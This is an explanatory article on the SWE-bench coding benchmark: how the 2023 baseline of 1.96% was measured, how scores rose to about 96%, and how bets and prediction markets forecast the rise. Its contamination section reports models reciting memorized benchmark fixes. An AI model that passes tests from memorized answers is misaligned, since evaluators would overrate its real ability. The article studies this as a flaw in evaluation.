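# The 2023 SWE-bench baseline of 1.96% and the coding forecasts built on it

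## How the 1.96% figure was measured

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix and extend real software ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), based mainly at Princeton University, collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from popular Python projects, gave them to five language models, and counted how many each model handled correctly. The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 2, handled 1.96% of them correctly.

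The 1.96% figure became a starting point for bets, prediction markets and surveys about how fast AI would learn to program. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), listed the top model at 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues checked by human annotators. Anyone forecasting from 1.96% had to judge how much of it reflected the models and how much reflected how the researchers ran them.

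GitHub is a website where programmers store code and edit it together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature can file an *issue*, a written report on the project's page. A programmer who has a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. The changes take the form of a *patch*, a file listing the lines to remove and add. Well-run projects also keep automated tests, short programs that call the code and check its output. A bug fix often comes with a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. SWE-bench relies on such tests because they let researchers grade a machine's fix without reading it.

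### From 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 issues

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark in three stages. In the first, they started from the most downloaded Python packages in August 2023 and collected about 90,000 pull requests (93,139 in the appendix) from 12 repositories, including the web framework Django, the plotting library matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the second, they kept only the 11,407 merged pull requests that fixed a linked issue and changed a test file.

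For each candidate, the researchers then installed the project as it stood before the fix, added the new tests, ran them, applied the human fix and ran them again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They dropped candidates that would not install or run, and those whose tests called a function or class that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 candidates, of which 850 (37%) come from Django and 11 from Flask, a small web framework.

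The average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, not counting tests, and the average issue is 195 words long. The average human fix edits 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. A few large fixes raise that average (the largest edits 5,888 lines), and the median fix changes about 15 lines in a single function. The typical task is therefore a small edit in a large codebase, and much of the work is finding where to make it.

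Every issue has at least one solution that passes its tests, because a human wrote one, so a score of 100% is possible in principle. But some of the tests are faulty, so passing them is not always a fair requirement. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a 500-issue subset that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released to avoid these faults.

### One attempt, step by step

A language model processes text as tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and can handle only a limited number at once. In 2023 the limit was 16,385 for ChatGPT-3.5, 32,768 for GPT-4 and 100,000 for Claude 2, all too small for a codebase of 438,000 lines. The researchers therefore had to choose which files to give the model, and they tried two ways of doing so.

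*BM25 retrieval* is a keyword-matching method from search engines. It scores each file by how often the issue's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and corrects for the file's length. Jimenez and colleagues put each file's path at the top of its text so that an issue mentioning a filename would match that file. They took the highest-scoring files up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens, and reported each model's best result across the limits it could handle.

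In *oracle retrieval*, the model receives exactly the files that the human fix edited, excluding test files. The researchers describe this as less realistic, since an engineer does not know in advance which files will need changing. Later comparisons often call BM25 the "unassisted" setting and oracle retrieval the "assisted" one.

Once the files were chosen, the researchers combined brief instructions, the text of the issue, the files, and a sample patch showing the format into one long prompt. The model had to write its patch from that prompt alone, without opening another file, searching the project, running the code or seeing a test result. Because generation was expensive, the researchers produced only one patch per issue, taking the model's most probable next token at every step.

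A script then takes a fresh copy of the project, installs it, adds the human programmer's tests and applies the model's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the script tries to repair it by removing surplus context lines and recalculating the line numbers in its headers. If it still does not fit, the attempt scores zero. Otherwise the script runs the tests. Every test that the human fix turned from failing to passing must pass, and so must every test that passed both before and after the human fix (a median of 51 per issue). A missing test result counts as a failure. The *resolve rate* is the share of issues that get through all of this, which for Claude 2 with BM25 was

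45 ÷ 2,294 ≈ 1.96%.

A partly correct fix earns no credit, as one of the paper's examples, an issue labeled sphinx-8713, shows. Sphinx is a program that generates documentation, and its napoleon extension reads the comments in which programmers describe their functions. A user reported that napoleon formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a setting called napoleon_use_param was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for the task, attempted the fix under oracle retrieval, so its input of 20,882 tokens included the right file. It edited the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. SWE-Llama's version therefore failed a test that compares the output with the setting off.

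Sphinx's documentation lists the setting as on by default, so the patch would probably have fixed the bug for most users. The attempt counts the same in the resolve rate as submitting no patch.

### The results

Few models in 2023 could process inputs this long. Besides Claude 2, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of SWE-Llama. They made SWE-Llama by further training Meta's open CodeLlama models on issues and fixes from 37 other Python projects.

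| Model | Resolved, BM25 | Patches that applied, BM25 | Resolved, oracle | Patches that applied, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 43% | 4.8% | 63% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 54% | 4.0% | 69% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 52% | 3.0% | 68% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 26% | 0.5% | 22% |
| GPT-4 (25% sample) | 0.00% | 15% | 1.7% | 26% |

The oracle columns are the paper's counts divided by the number of issues, and the count of applied patches includes those the script had to repair. Claude 2's 1.96% is 45 issues, and its 4.8% is 110. Counts this small are a bit noisy. If the 2,294 issues were a random draw from a larger pool, the 95% range around 1.96% would be roughly 1.5% to 2.6%.

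GPT-4's score of 0.00% is not a sound measure of what it knew about programming. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4 on a random quarter of the issues, 574 of them. At Claude 2's rate it would have resolved about 11, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the zero. However, only 15% of GPT-4's patches applied, so the script never tested the other 85%. The researchers also tried a variant of oracle retrieval in which they cut each file down to the lines that the human fix edited, plus 15 lines on either side. In that variant, GPT-4 resolved 3.4% of issues and Claude 2 resolved 5.9%.

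The ranking of the other models also depended on the retrieval setting. SWE-Llama 13b came close to Claude 2 under oracle retrieval, where it resolved 91 issues to Claude 2's 110, but its score fell to about a third of Claude 2's under BM25. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that its training caused the drop, because SWE-Llama had learned from examples in which every file in the prompt needed an edit, and most files retrieved by BM25 do not.

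### What held the score down

At the 13,000-token limit, where Claude 2 got its 1.96%, BM25 found at least one of the files that needed fixing for only 34.77% of issues, and all of them for 26.09%. For the other issues, nearly two thirds of the total, Claude 2 had to fix code it had not been shown.

Raising the token limit brings in more of the right files. At 50,000 tokens, BM25 found at least one for 58.38% of issues. But Claude 2's score fell to 1.87% at 27,000 tokens and 1.22% at 50,000, and both SWE-Llama models dropped to zero at 50,000. Most of the added text was irrelevant to the issue, and the models got worse at locating the relevant code. Removing irrelevant code in the cut-down oracle variant raised Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 5.9%, which fits this explanation.

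Formatting problems also lowered scores. About 57% of Claude 2's attempts with BM25 retrieval failed because the patch did not apply, even after the repair script tried to fix it. The researchers tried asking for whole rewritten files instead of patches, but under oracle retrieval this lowered Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 2.2%.

Most of the patches that applied were wrong. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's oracle patches by outcome. Of these, 110 resolved the issue. Another 471 made no target test pass but broke nothing, and 436 made none pass and broke something that had worked before. Another 26 passed all the target tests but broke an older one. This breakdown seems to leave out patches that needed repair, which would explain why it covers 47% of the issues and not 63%. Claude 2 also tended to write too little. Its patches that applied averaged 19.6 lines, while the human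 patches for the same issues averaged 44.1.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between the two settings comes from the search for files. Suppose that Claude 2 resolves 4.8% of issues when BM25 has found at least one needed file, just as it does under oracle retrieval, and none when BM25 has found nothing. The expected score is then

4.8% × 34.77% ≈ 1.7%,

or about 38 issues, close to the actual 45. This assumes equal solve rates: that the issues on which BM25 succeeds are no easier or harder for Claude 2 than the rest, and that one needed file among several irrelevant ones is as good as the exact set. Neither is likely to be quite true. An issue that names the faulty file is easy for a keyword search and probably easier to fix too, which would push the real score above the estimate. Missing one of two needed files would push it below, and if one counts only the issues for which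 BM25 found every file, the estimate drops to about 1.3%.

Poor file search seems to account for most of the difference between 4.8% and 1.96%. A forecaster could reasonably have expected better search to more than double the headline score with no improvement in the model. But search does not explain why both scores are so low, because Claude 2 still failed on 95% of the issues when it was given the right files.

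Memorization could instead have inflated the score. The human fixes are public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this contamination by comparing issues from before 2023 with later ones. With oracle retrieval, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the earlier issues and 4.23% of the later ones. The difference is small, but the later group has only 244 issues, of which Claude 2 resolved about ten, so the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

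### Which number the paper led with

The paper's headline result changed between versions. The abstract of the first version, dated October 10, 2023, led with the oracle figure of 4.8%. The abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, has 3.6% for Claude 2 and 1.3% for GPT-4, also under oracle retrieval, and looks like an earlier draft. The published version, *SWE-bench* (2024), presented in Vienna in May 2024, leads with 1.96%. Jimenez and colleagues also list 1.96% on the SWE-bench website as the score of their initial baseline.

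The later choice is better, since nobody fixing a real bug has an oracle to identify the files that need editing. But the change means two people citing the same paper could start from numbers that differ by a factor of almost 2.5.

A later revision also added Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, to the BM25 results. It scored 3.79%, although the paper's text still calls Claude 2 the best performer. The newer model nearly doubled the score with little else changed, since it used the same kind of file search and made one attempt per issue.

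Jimenez and colleagues offered 1.96% as a baseline from "the simplest and most straight-forward approaches", not as the most that the models of 2023 could do. They encouraged others to try agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. In an appendix, they suggested that it could be useful to let a model run its fix against the existing tests and then decide whether to keep editing. The SWE-bench team has since explained that it was at first mainly interested in evaluating language models rather than the software around them. The same group later built an agent, SWE-agent, which scored 12.47%.

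## How scores rose from 2%, and what the rise measured

The best score rose from SWE-agent's early 12.47% to 96% by July 2026, but the two scores come from different sets of issues. People quote scores from the full set, SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-bench Lite. Lite has 300 of the more self-contained issues, which Jimenez and colleagues selected to make testing cheaper.

| Date | System | Full | Lite | Verified |
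|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with BM25 | 1.96% | | |
| March 2024 | Devin (sample of 570 issues) | 13.86% | | |
| August 2024 | Best on each leaderboard | 20% | 43% | |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 16% | | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | | | 49% |
| End of 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | 29.4% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 | | | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | | | 74.5% |
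| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | | | 95.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | | | 96.0% |

The first laboratory-reported score above 90% appears to be the 93.9% that Anthropic gave for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had scored 80.8%. On June 9, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 95% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. The two are the same model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reported 96.0%. Independent tests gave similar scores. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists Vals AI's results as 97.0% for Opus 5, 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.4% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with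 downloadable weights.

The laboratories have since switched to other tests. OpenAI stopped using Verified on February 23, 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The July system card for Opus 5 had a section on Verified and three other SWE-bench variants. The same section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers only the other three. The coding results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes a newer model, include 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a harder benchmark.

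### Why "2% to 81%" joins two tests

The often-cited rise from 2% to 81% on SWE-bench in about two years compares scores on two different tests. The 2% is Claude 2's score on the full set, and the 81% is a score on Verified, which is much easier. When OpenAI ran GPT-4o with Agentless, a publicly available program for fixing issues with a language model, it resolved 33.2% of Verified, about double the 16% that the same combination had scored on the full set. If Claude 2's score had grown in the same proportion, the rise would have started at about 4%.

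OpenAI had a safety reason for making a fairer test. It used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming able to work autonomously, a possible source of severe risk under its Preparedness Framework. Impossible questions would make a model look less capable than it was. In one such question, from scikit-learn, a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The issue did not mention a warning, but to pass, a fix had to print one saying that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the maintainers had settled on while discussing their own fix.

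To find faulty issues, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 issues drawn at random from the full set, with three developers on each. It threw out an issue if any one of the three saw a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% overall, which it concedes was probably overzealous. From the issues that survived, it kept as many of the long tasks as it could and filled the rest of the final set at random.

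Verified's tasks are also somewhat easier. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish more than 90% of them in under an hour, compared with 77.8% of the full set's. But scores were still higher on Verified when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated length, so the mix of short and long tasks can't fully explain the difference.

In the best like-for-like comparison, scores on the full set rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 29.4% at the end of 2024, or from 45 resolved issues to roughly 670. The comparison ends there because the laboratories had switched to Verified. Only the questions stayed the same, since Claude 2 had to answer from a single prompt, whereas the later systems could search the project and run its code.

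### Better models and better scaffolds

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it search files, run code and retry. *Elicitation* is the work on scaffolds, tools and prompts to get the best out of a given model. A SWE-bench score reflects both the model and the elicitation, so forecasters extending a trend need some idea of how much each contributed.

Claude 3 Opus scored 3.79% under the original BM25 method, which is the clearest early measure of how much of the rise came from the model. In March 2024, the month Anthropic released that model, the startup Cognition reported that its software engineering agent, Devin, had scored 13.86%, seven times the baseline. Devin resolved 79 of 570 randomly chosen issues, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), so the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 17%.

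Devin received the issue and a copy of the project, and had up to 45 minutes to navigate the files on its own. Of its successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition takes as a sign that trying things and reacting to the results helped. In one of these runs, Devin copied a faulty line of code from the issue, then corrected it after running the tests and seeing the errors. Claude 2 could not run tests and revise its work in this way. Cognition did not say which models Devin used, so nobody outside the company can tell exactly how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the agent scaffold. But a new frontier model without a scaffold was scoring less than 4%, so the model alone probably doesn't explain the rest of the gain.

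Changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite about tenfold, according to OpenAI's figures. The model scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved files and prompted it for a patch, much like the one in the 2023 paper, and 28.3% with CodeR, a later agent scaffold.

The multiples became smaller as models improved. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, gives several cases from Verified. GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with Agentless, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless. Some models did badly in Epoch AI's runs because they could not call the tools properly.

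Published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Verified range from about 33% with a simple scaffold to 62.2% with the best public one. This gap probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because Anthropic released two models under that name. The older version solved 30 of 95 issues (32%) in one set of Epoch AI's runs, which suggests that the 33% score came from that version. The updated version scored 49%, above the previous record of 45%, with a scaffold that Anthropic deliberately limited to a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The best public scaffold therefore raised the updated version's score by about 13 points over a simple one.

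On those same 95 issues, with the same scaffold, the pass rate rose from 32% for the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Scaffolds seem to explain most of the early jump from 2% into the teens and twenties, while better models seem to explain most of the later rise on Verified.

Small differences between laboratories' reported scores mean little. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, above the 74.5% of Claude Opus 4.1, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. If the other 23 counted as failures, GPT-5's score would be about 71.5%.

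### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI argued for abandoning Verified after investigating why progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or flaws in the questions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

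In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct fix could lack. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, requires a function named get_annotation, although the issue never mentions that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the issue did not describe. For example, a task from the algebra package SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

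The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of Verified. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated the share at 5% to 10%. They looked at the roughly 17% of tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, read 40 of them closely and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

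OpenAI's audit deserves more weight on how many tasks are faulty, since it covered more tasks with more reviewers. But a faulty test affects the score only if it rejects a correct fix, which may be fairly rare. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue. Epoch AI still cites its 5% to 10% estimate, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

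Either estimate would suggest a ceiling on scores, at about 84% on OpenAI's figures and 90% to 95% on Epoch AI's. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a LessWrong forum discussion, had thought it clear that scores would level off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible.

Opus 5 scored 96.0%, above both ceilings, which means it fails about 20 tasks per run. Even if all 20 were among the 82 that OpenAI called "extremely difficult or impossible", Opus 5 must be passing at least 62 of them. Perhaps many were never impossible, since a model can sometimes guess the name or behavior that a test expects, or Opus 5 may have seen the answers.

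### Contamination

Jimenez and colleagues had found little sign of contamination in Claude 2, but by 2026 the issues and their fixes had been public for years. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

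OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each Verified task, with 15 turns to draw out memorized details. All three could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the issue for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and no longer showed meaningful progress in real software development.

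The recitations prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. Six weeks later Anthropic tried to measure the effect for Mythos Preview. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory, looking for signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every task that looked memorized by any of the models it was comparing, and rescored the models on the remaining tasks. At its main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three SWE-bench variants, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

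This is decent evidence that memorization does not explain most of the jump from 80.8% to 93.9%. Mythos Preview also scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant with less exposure, up from Opus 4.6's 53.4%. The method is a weaker check on the absolute scores, because a model that remembered only the name edit_only and wrote the rest of the code itself could easily escape detection. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks.

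### Tests that accept bad fixes

Other faults push scores up. In *UTBoost* (ACL 2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write additional tests for Lite and Verified. They ran these on the human fix and on patches that had already passed, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. In one task, from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The original test removes the x and y values together, so it passed a patch from an IBM agent that crashed when only an x value was missing.

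With the new tests and a repaired program for reading test results, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as correct, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Correcting them changed 18 rankings on Lite and 11 on Verified, where the top two entries became tied. The effect on scores was small, but the entries were so close together that the rankings changed. The Verified leaderboard had about 45 entries, judging from the percentages in the paper, so the average entry lost fewer than four of its 500 tasks.

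A patch can pass even a thorough set of tests and still fall short of what real projects require, as METR showed in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, and asked them to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any pull request. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and covered 95 issues from Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written a patch. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

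After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The share of issues with a mergeable patch averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting and elicitation could remove many of the problems. Human contributors can normally respond to a reviewer, but each agent had only one attempt and no chance to do so. The study also used only four reviewers, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predates all the scores above 80%.

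Anyone extrapolating the benchmark needs to know whether mergeable work was also improving more slowly than the scores. METR estimates that it was, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that had not set a record on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower trend.

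## Bets and markets that started from the 2023 figure

Some people wrote forecasting questions based on the paper's two headline scores, 1.96% unassisted and 4.8% assisted, before Cognition announced Devin in March 2024. Most of these questions are on Manifold, a prediction market where traders use play money called mana (Ṁ). A share pays Ṁ1 if its outcome happens, so its price works as a probability. A trader who pays Ṁ0.70 for a share thinks the outcome is at least 70% likely.

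Manifold's *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* is a set of yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Its description gives the best score as 1.96%, and the first four thresholds are 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Devin's score of 13.86% passed the 4% and 8% thresholds.

A related Manifold market, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench WITH assistance, by 2028?*, starts from 4.80%. One trader called Devin's result misleading because Cognition had used a small subset containing only pull requests. Others replied that every SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, and that Cognition had drawn a random 25% sample, as the original researchers had for GPT-4.

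| Threshold | Odds without assistance, April 19, 2025 | Odds with assistance, October 30, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 92% |
| 60% | 97% | 89% |
| 70% | 93% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% | 79% |
| 80% | 93% | 72% |
| 85% | 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | |
| 95% | 80% | |

These odds contradict each other. Traders thought a score of at least 60% was more likely than a score of at least 50%, even though any system that reaches 60% has also reached 50%. The odds of reaching 80% were 21 points lower when the model was told which files to edit, although that should only help it and scores had risen in the six months between the two dates.

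With only 26 traders on one ladder and 21 on the other, small bets could move the odds a lot. Manifold had the 95% threshold at 89% on April 11, 2025, and at 80% eight days later, although traders had bet only about Ṁ80 more on the ladder in that time. Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but that average covers the whole site, so it is weak evidence that markets this small were accurate.

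The questions about assisted scores had a further problem, which traders identified in comments on Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Assisted] in October 2024* ("SOTA" means state of the art, here the best score). One proposed that, if nobody submitted new assisted results, the question should settle the same way as the matching unassisted question. Another objected that "assisted" had meant that researchers supplied the exact files, whereas agents now found the files themselves. Developers therefore had little reason to run the assisted test, so the questions based on the 4.8% figure were about a score that hardly anyone still measured.

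How the unassisted ladder settles may depend on whether scores on SWE-bench Verified or the full SWE-bench set count. On Verified, models have already passed every threshold more than a year early, since Vals AI reports a score of 97.00% for Claude Opus 5. But the 1.96% in the description is a score on the full set, where the best result at the end of 2024 was 29.4%, short of the 32% threshold.

### A line through two points

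By mid-March 2024, a forecaster could extrapolate from two unassisted scores, 1.96% in October 2023 and Cognition's 13.86% five months later. The calculation below extends those two points by nine and a half months, to the end of 2024, as an illustration and not as anyone's published forecast.

A straight line adds the same number of percentage points every month:

13.86 + (11.90 ÷ 5) × 9.5 ≈ 36%.

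A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens as it nears 100%, which suits a score that cannot go higher. On such a curve the odds (the share of issues resolved divided by the share not resolved) grow by a constant factor. They went from 0.020 to 0.161 between the two dates, a factor of about 8, so by the end of the year they would be

0.161 × 8.05^1.9 ≈ 8.5,

which corresponds to a score of about 89%.

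The score on the full set reached 29.4%. The straight-line forecast was 7 points too high and the logistic forecast was 60 points too high, although a logistic curve makes more sense for a score that can't exceed 100%.

Most of the jump from 1.96% to 13.86% probably came from adding a scaffold. This made the data a poor basis for forecasts, because developers could keep improving their scaffolds but couldn't repeat the gain from first giving a model tools.

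Claude 3 Opus, released in the same month as Devin, scored 3.79%, which gives a rough idea of the trend without the gain from scaffolds. A straight line through 1.96% and 3.79% reaches about 7% by the end of 2024, and a logistic curve reaches about 13%. Both figures are far too low because they leave out scaffolds.

Progress after Devin was steadier. *swebench-test*, a page that compares leaderboard entries, lists SWE-agent at 18.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, up from its original 12.47%. Amazon's agent scored 19.7% in July, and the Honeycomb agent scored 22.1% in August. The odds of resolving an issue grew by a factor of 8 in the five months before Devin's result and by a factor of 2.6 from then to the end of the year.

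The straight-line forecast came fairly close, but I would not credit the method, because two errors seem to have offset each other. It assumed that a one-time gain from scaffolds would continue, and it ignored that scores tend to rise faster as they move up from a low base.

### Forecasts for the end of 2024

Metaculus is a forecasting site where users submit probability distributions instead of trading shares. Its question *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) opened on March 24, twelve days after Devin's announcement, and drew 25 forecasters. Their last median was 30.9%, and the actual best score was 29.4%.

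That accuracy means little, because forecasters could update until December 31. The best benchmark score cannot fall, and forecasters put a quarter of their final probability below 29.44%, almost exactly the winning score. They were probably reading the leaderboard and leaving some room for a late entry. Metaculus also gives the group a baseline score of 59.1, where spreading probability evenly over the range would earn zero. The group therefore beat an uninformed guess, but its expectations in March cannot be inferred from the baseline score.

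Odds from before a deadline are better evidence of what traders expected. Manifold's *SOTA on a SWE-bench [Unassisted] in October 2024* lists a starting score of "<2%" and was due to resolve based on the leaderboard's standings on October 11. On September 20, traders gave a 70% chance to a score between 35% and 60%, and 26% to one between 15% and 35%.

On the full set, the lower range was almost certainly right, since the best score was 22.1% in August and 29.4% at the end of the year. One trader cited a technical report from the startup Cosine on its coding assistant, Genie, to argue that the best score was already 30%, but that is also in the lower range. *Agentic Coding Strides Forward* describes Genie as a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o.

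The question refers only to "the leaderboard", so the traders may have had a different test set in mind, such as Lite. The best score on Lite had already reached 43% by mid-2024, which would make 35% to 60% a safe bet. Another trader believed the leaderboard's results were fake and offered Ṁ1,000 on a score below 15%. But the question was to settle by the leaderboard, so even a fake score would have counted.

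The software entrepreneur Anton Osika wrote the Manifold question *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, which asks about the assisted score at the end of 2024 and starts from 4.8%. On September 20, traders gave a 90% chance to a score of at least 20%, a 46% chance to at least 40%, and a 16% chance to at least 80%. Interpolating between these gives a median forecast of about 38%. The question's wording covers only systems that receive the right files, so unassisted agents do not count. If they did, their 29.4% on the full set would have passed the 20% threshold and missed the other two.

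The 16% chance of reaching 80% was too high for all three sets. No system reached 80% on any of them in 2024, and the closest was o3, which scored 71.7% on Verified in December.

The answer to Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* in 2024 depended on whether the full set or Verified was used. During the year, traders received a proposal to switch the question to Verified, on the grounds that 100% was achievable there. The question would stay with the full set only if a majority voted against the switch. It resolved NO on January 1, 2025, which fits the full set's 29.4%. On Verified it would have resolved YES, based on o3's score and on Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, which gives about 62.2% as the last known score from 2024.

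Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, was more specific in the Manifold market *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*. He named the 2,294-issue set in the description and wrote that the first published result would decide the question. Traders put the probability at 65% in July 2025. But OpenAI had moved to SWE-bench Verified by then, and the 74.9% it reported for GPT-5 a month later was a score on that set. Naming the 2,294-issue set removed the ambiguity but created the risk that OpenAI would never publish the required score.

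### The LessWrong bet

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Introducing Devin* predicted that someone would build an agent scoring at least 80% on SWE-bench within six months, and had bet a friend on it at even odds. The friend would also judge the outcome. Even the logistic curve through 1.96% and 13.86% reaches only about 66% in that time.

The same reader guessed that Devin was just calls to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrapped in messy prompts and scaffolding, and thought large jumps in coding ability were likely whether or not this was true. But if the guess was right, it was a reason to expect a smaller second jump, because scaffolding had already produced its easiest gain.

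Another commenter warned that 80% was probably out of reach for any agent because the tests were often too specific. Six months later, the reader had lost the bet and paid. The reader now thought the benchmark was so broken that winning had probably been impossible, but admitted they would have lost anyway. The best score on the full set was around 22%.

OpenAI's review of the full set partly supports the excuse. An agent that resolved every issue OpenAI kept would still have had to resolve about 71% of the issues OpenAI discarded to reach 80%. OpenAI's filter was strict, so "probably impossible" may be too strong, but 80% was certainly much harder than the bettor had assumed.

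About a month before the bet ended, someone replied defending the idea behind it and disputing only the timing. They argued that better models would need less scaffolding and get more out of whatever scaffolding they had. In the same exchange, someone fitted a polynomial to SWE-bench scores by model release date. This "very naive extrapolation", as its writer called it, gave a score of at least 80% by November 2025.

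Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that month, but on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had just released Verified when the reply appeared, so the fitted scores probably came from the older sets. GPT-4o had scored about twice as high on Verified as on the full set, and nothing makes a polynomial level off near 100%. The date was right, but that is weak evidence for the method.

### Amodei's 90%

In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the best SWE-bench score had risen from "3 or 4%" at the start of the year to about 50% ten months later, with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He thought the score would probably be 90% in another year, but added that he did not know. About two hours later in the conversation, he changed his estimate to at least 90% in ten months, even though he expected progress to slow as scores approached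 100%.

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified were in the mid-to-high 70s ten months after the interview, in September 2025, and Opus 4.5 held the best score, 80.9%, after a year. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the score forecast for one year after the interview was reached about five months late.

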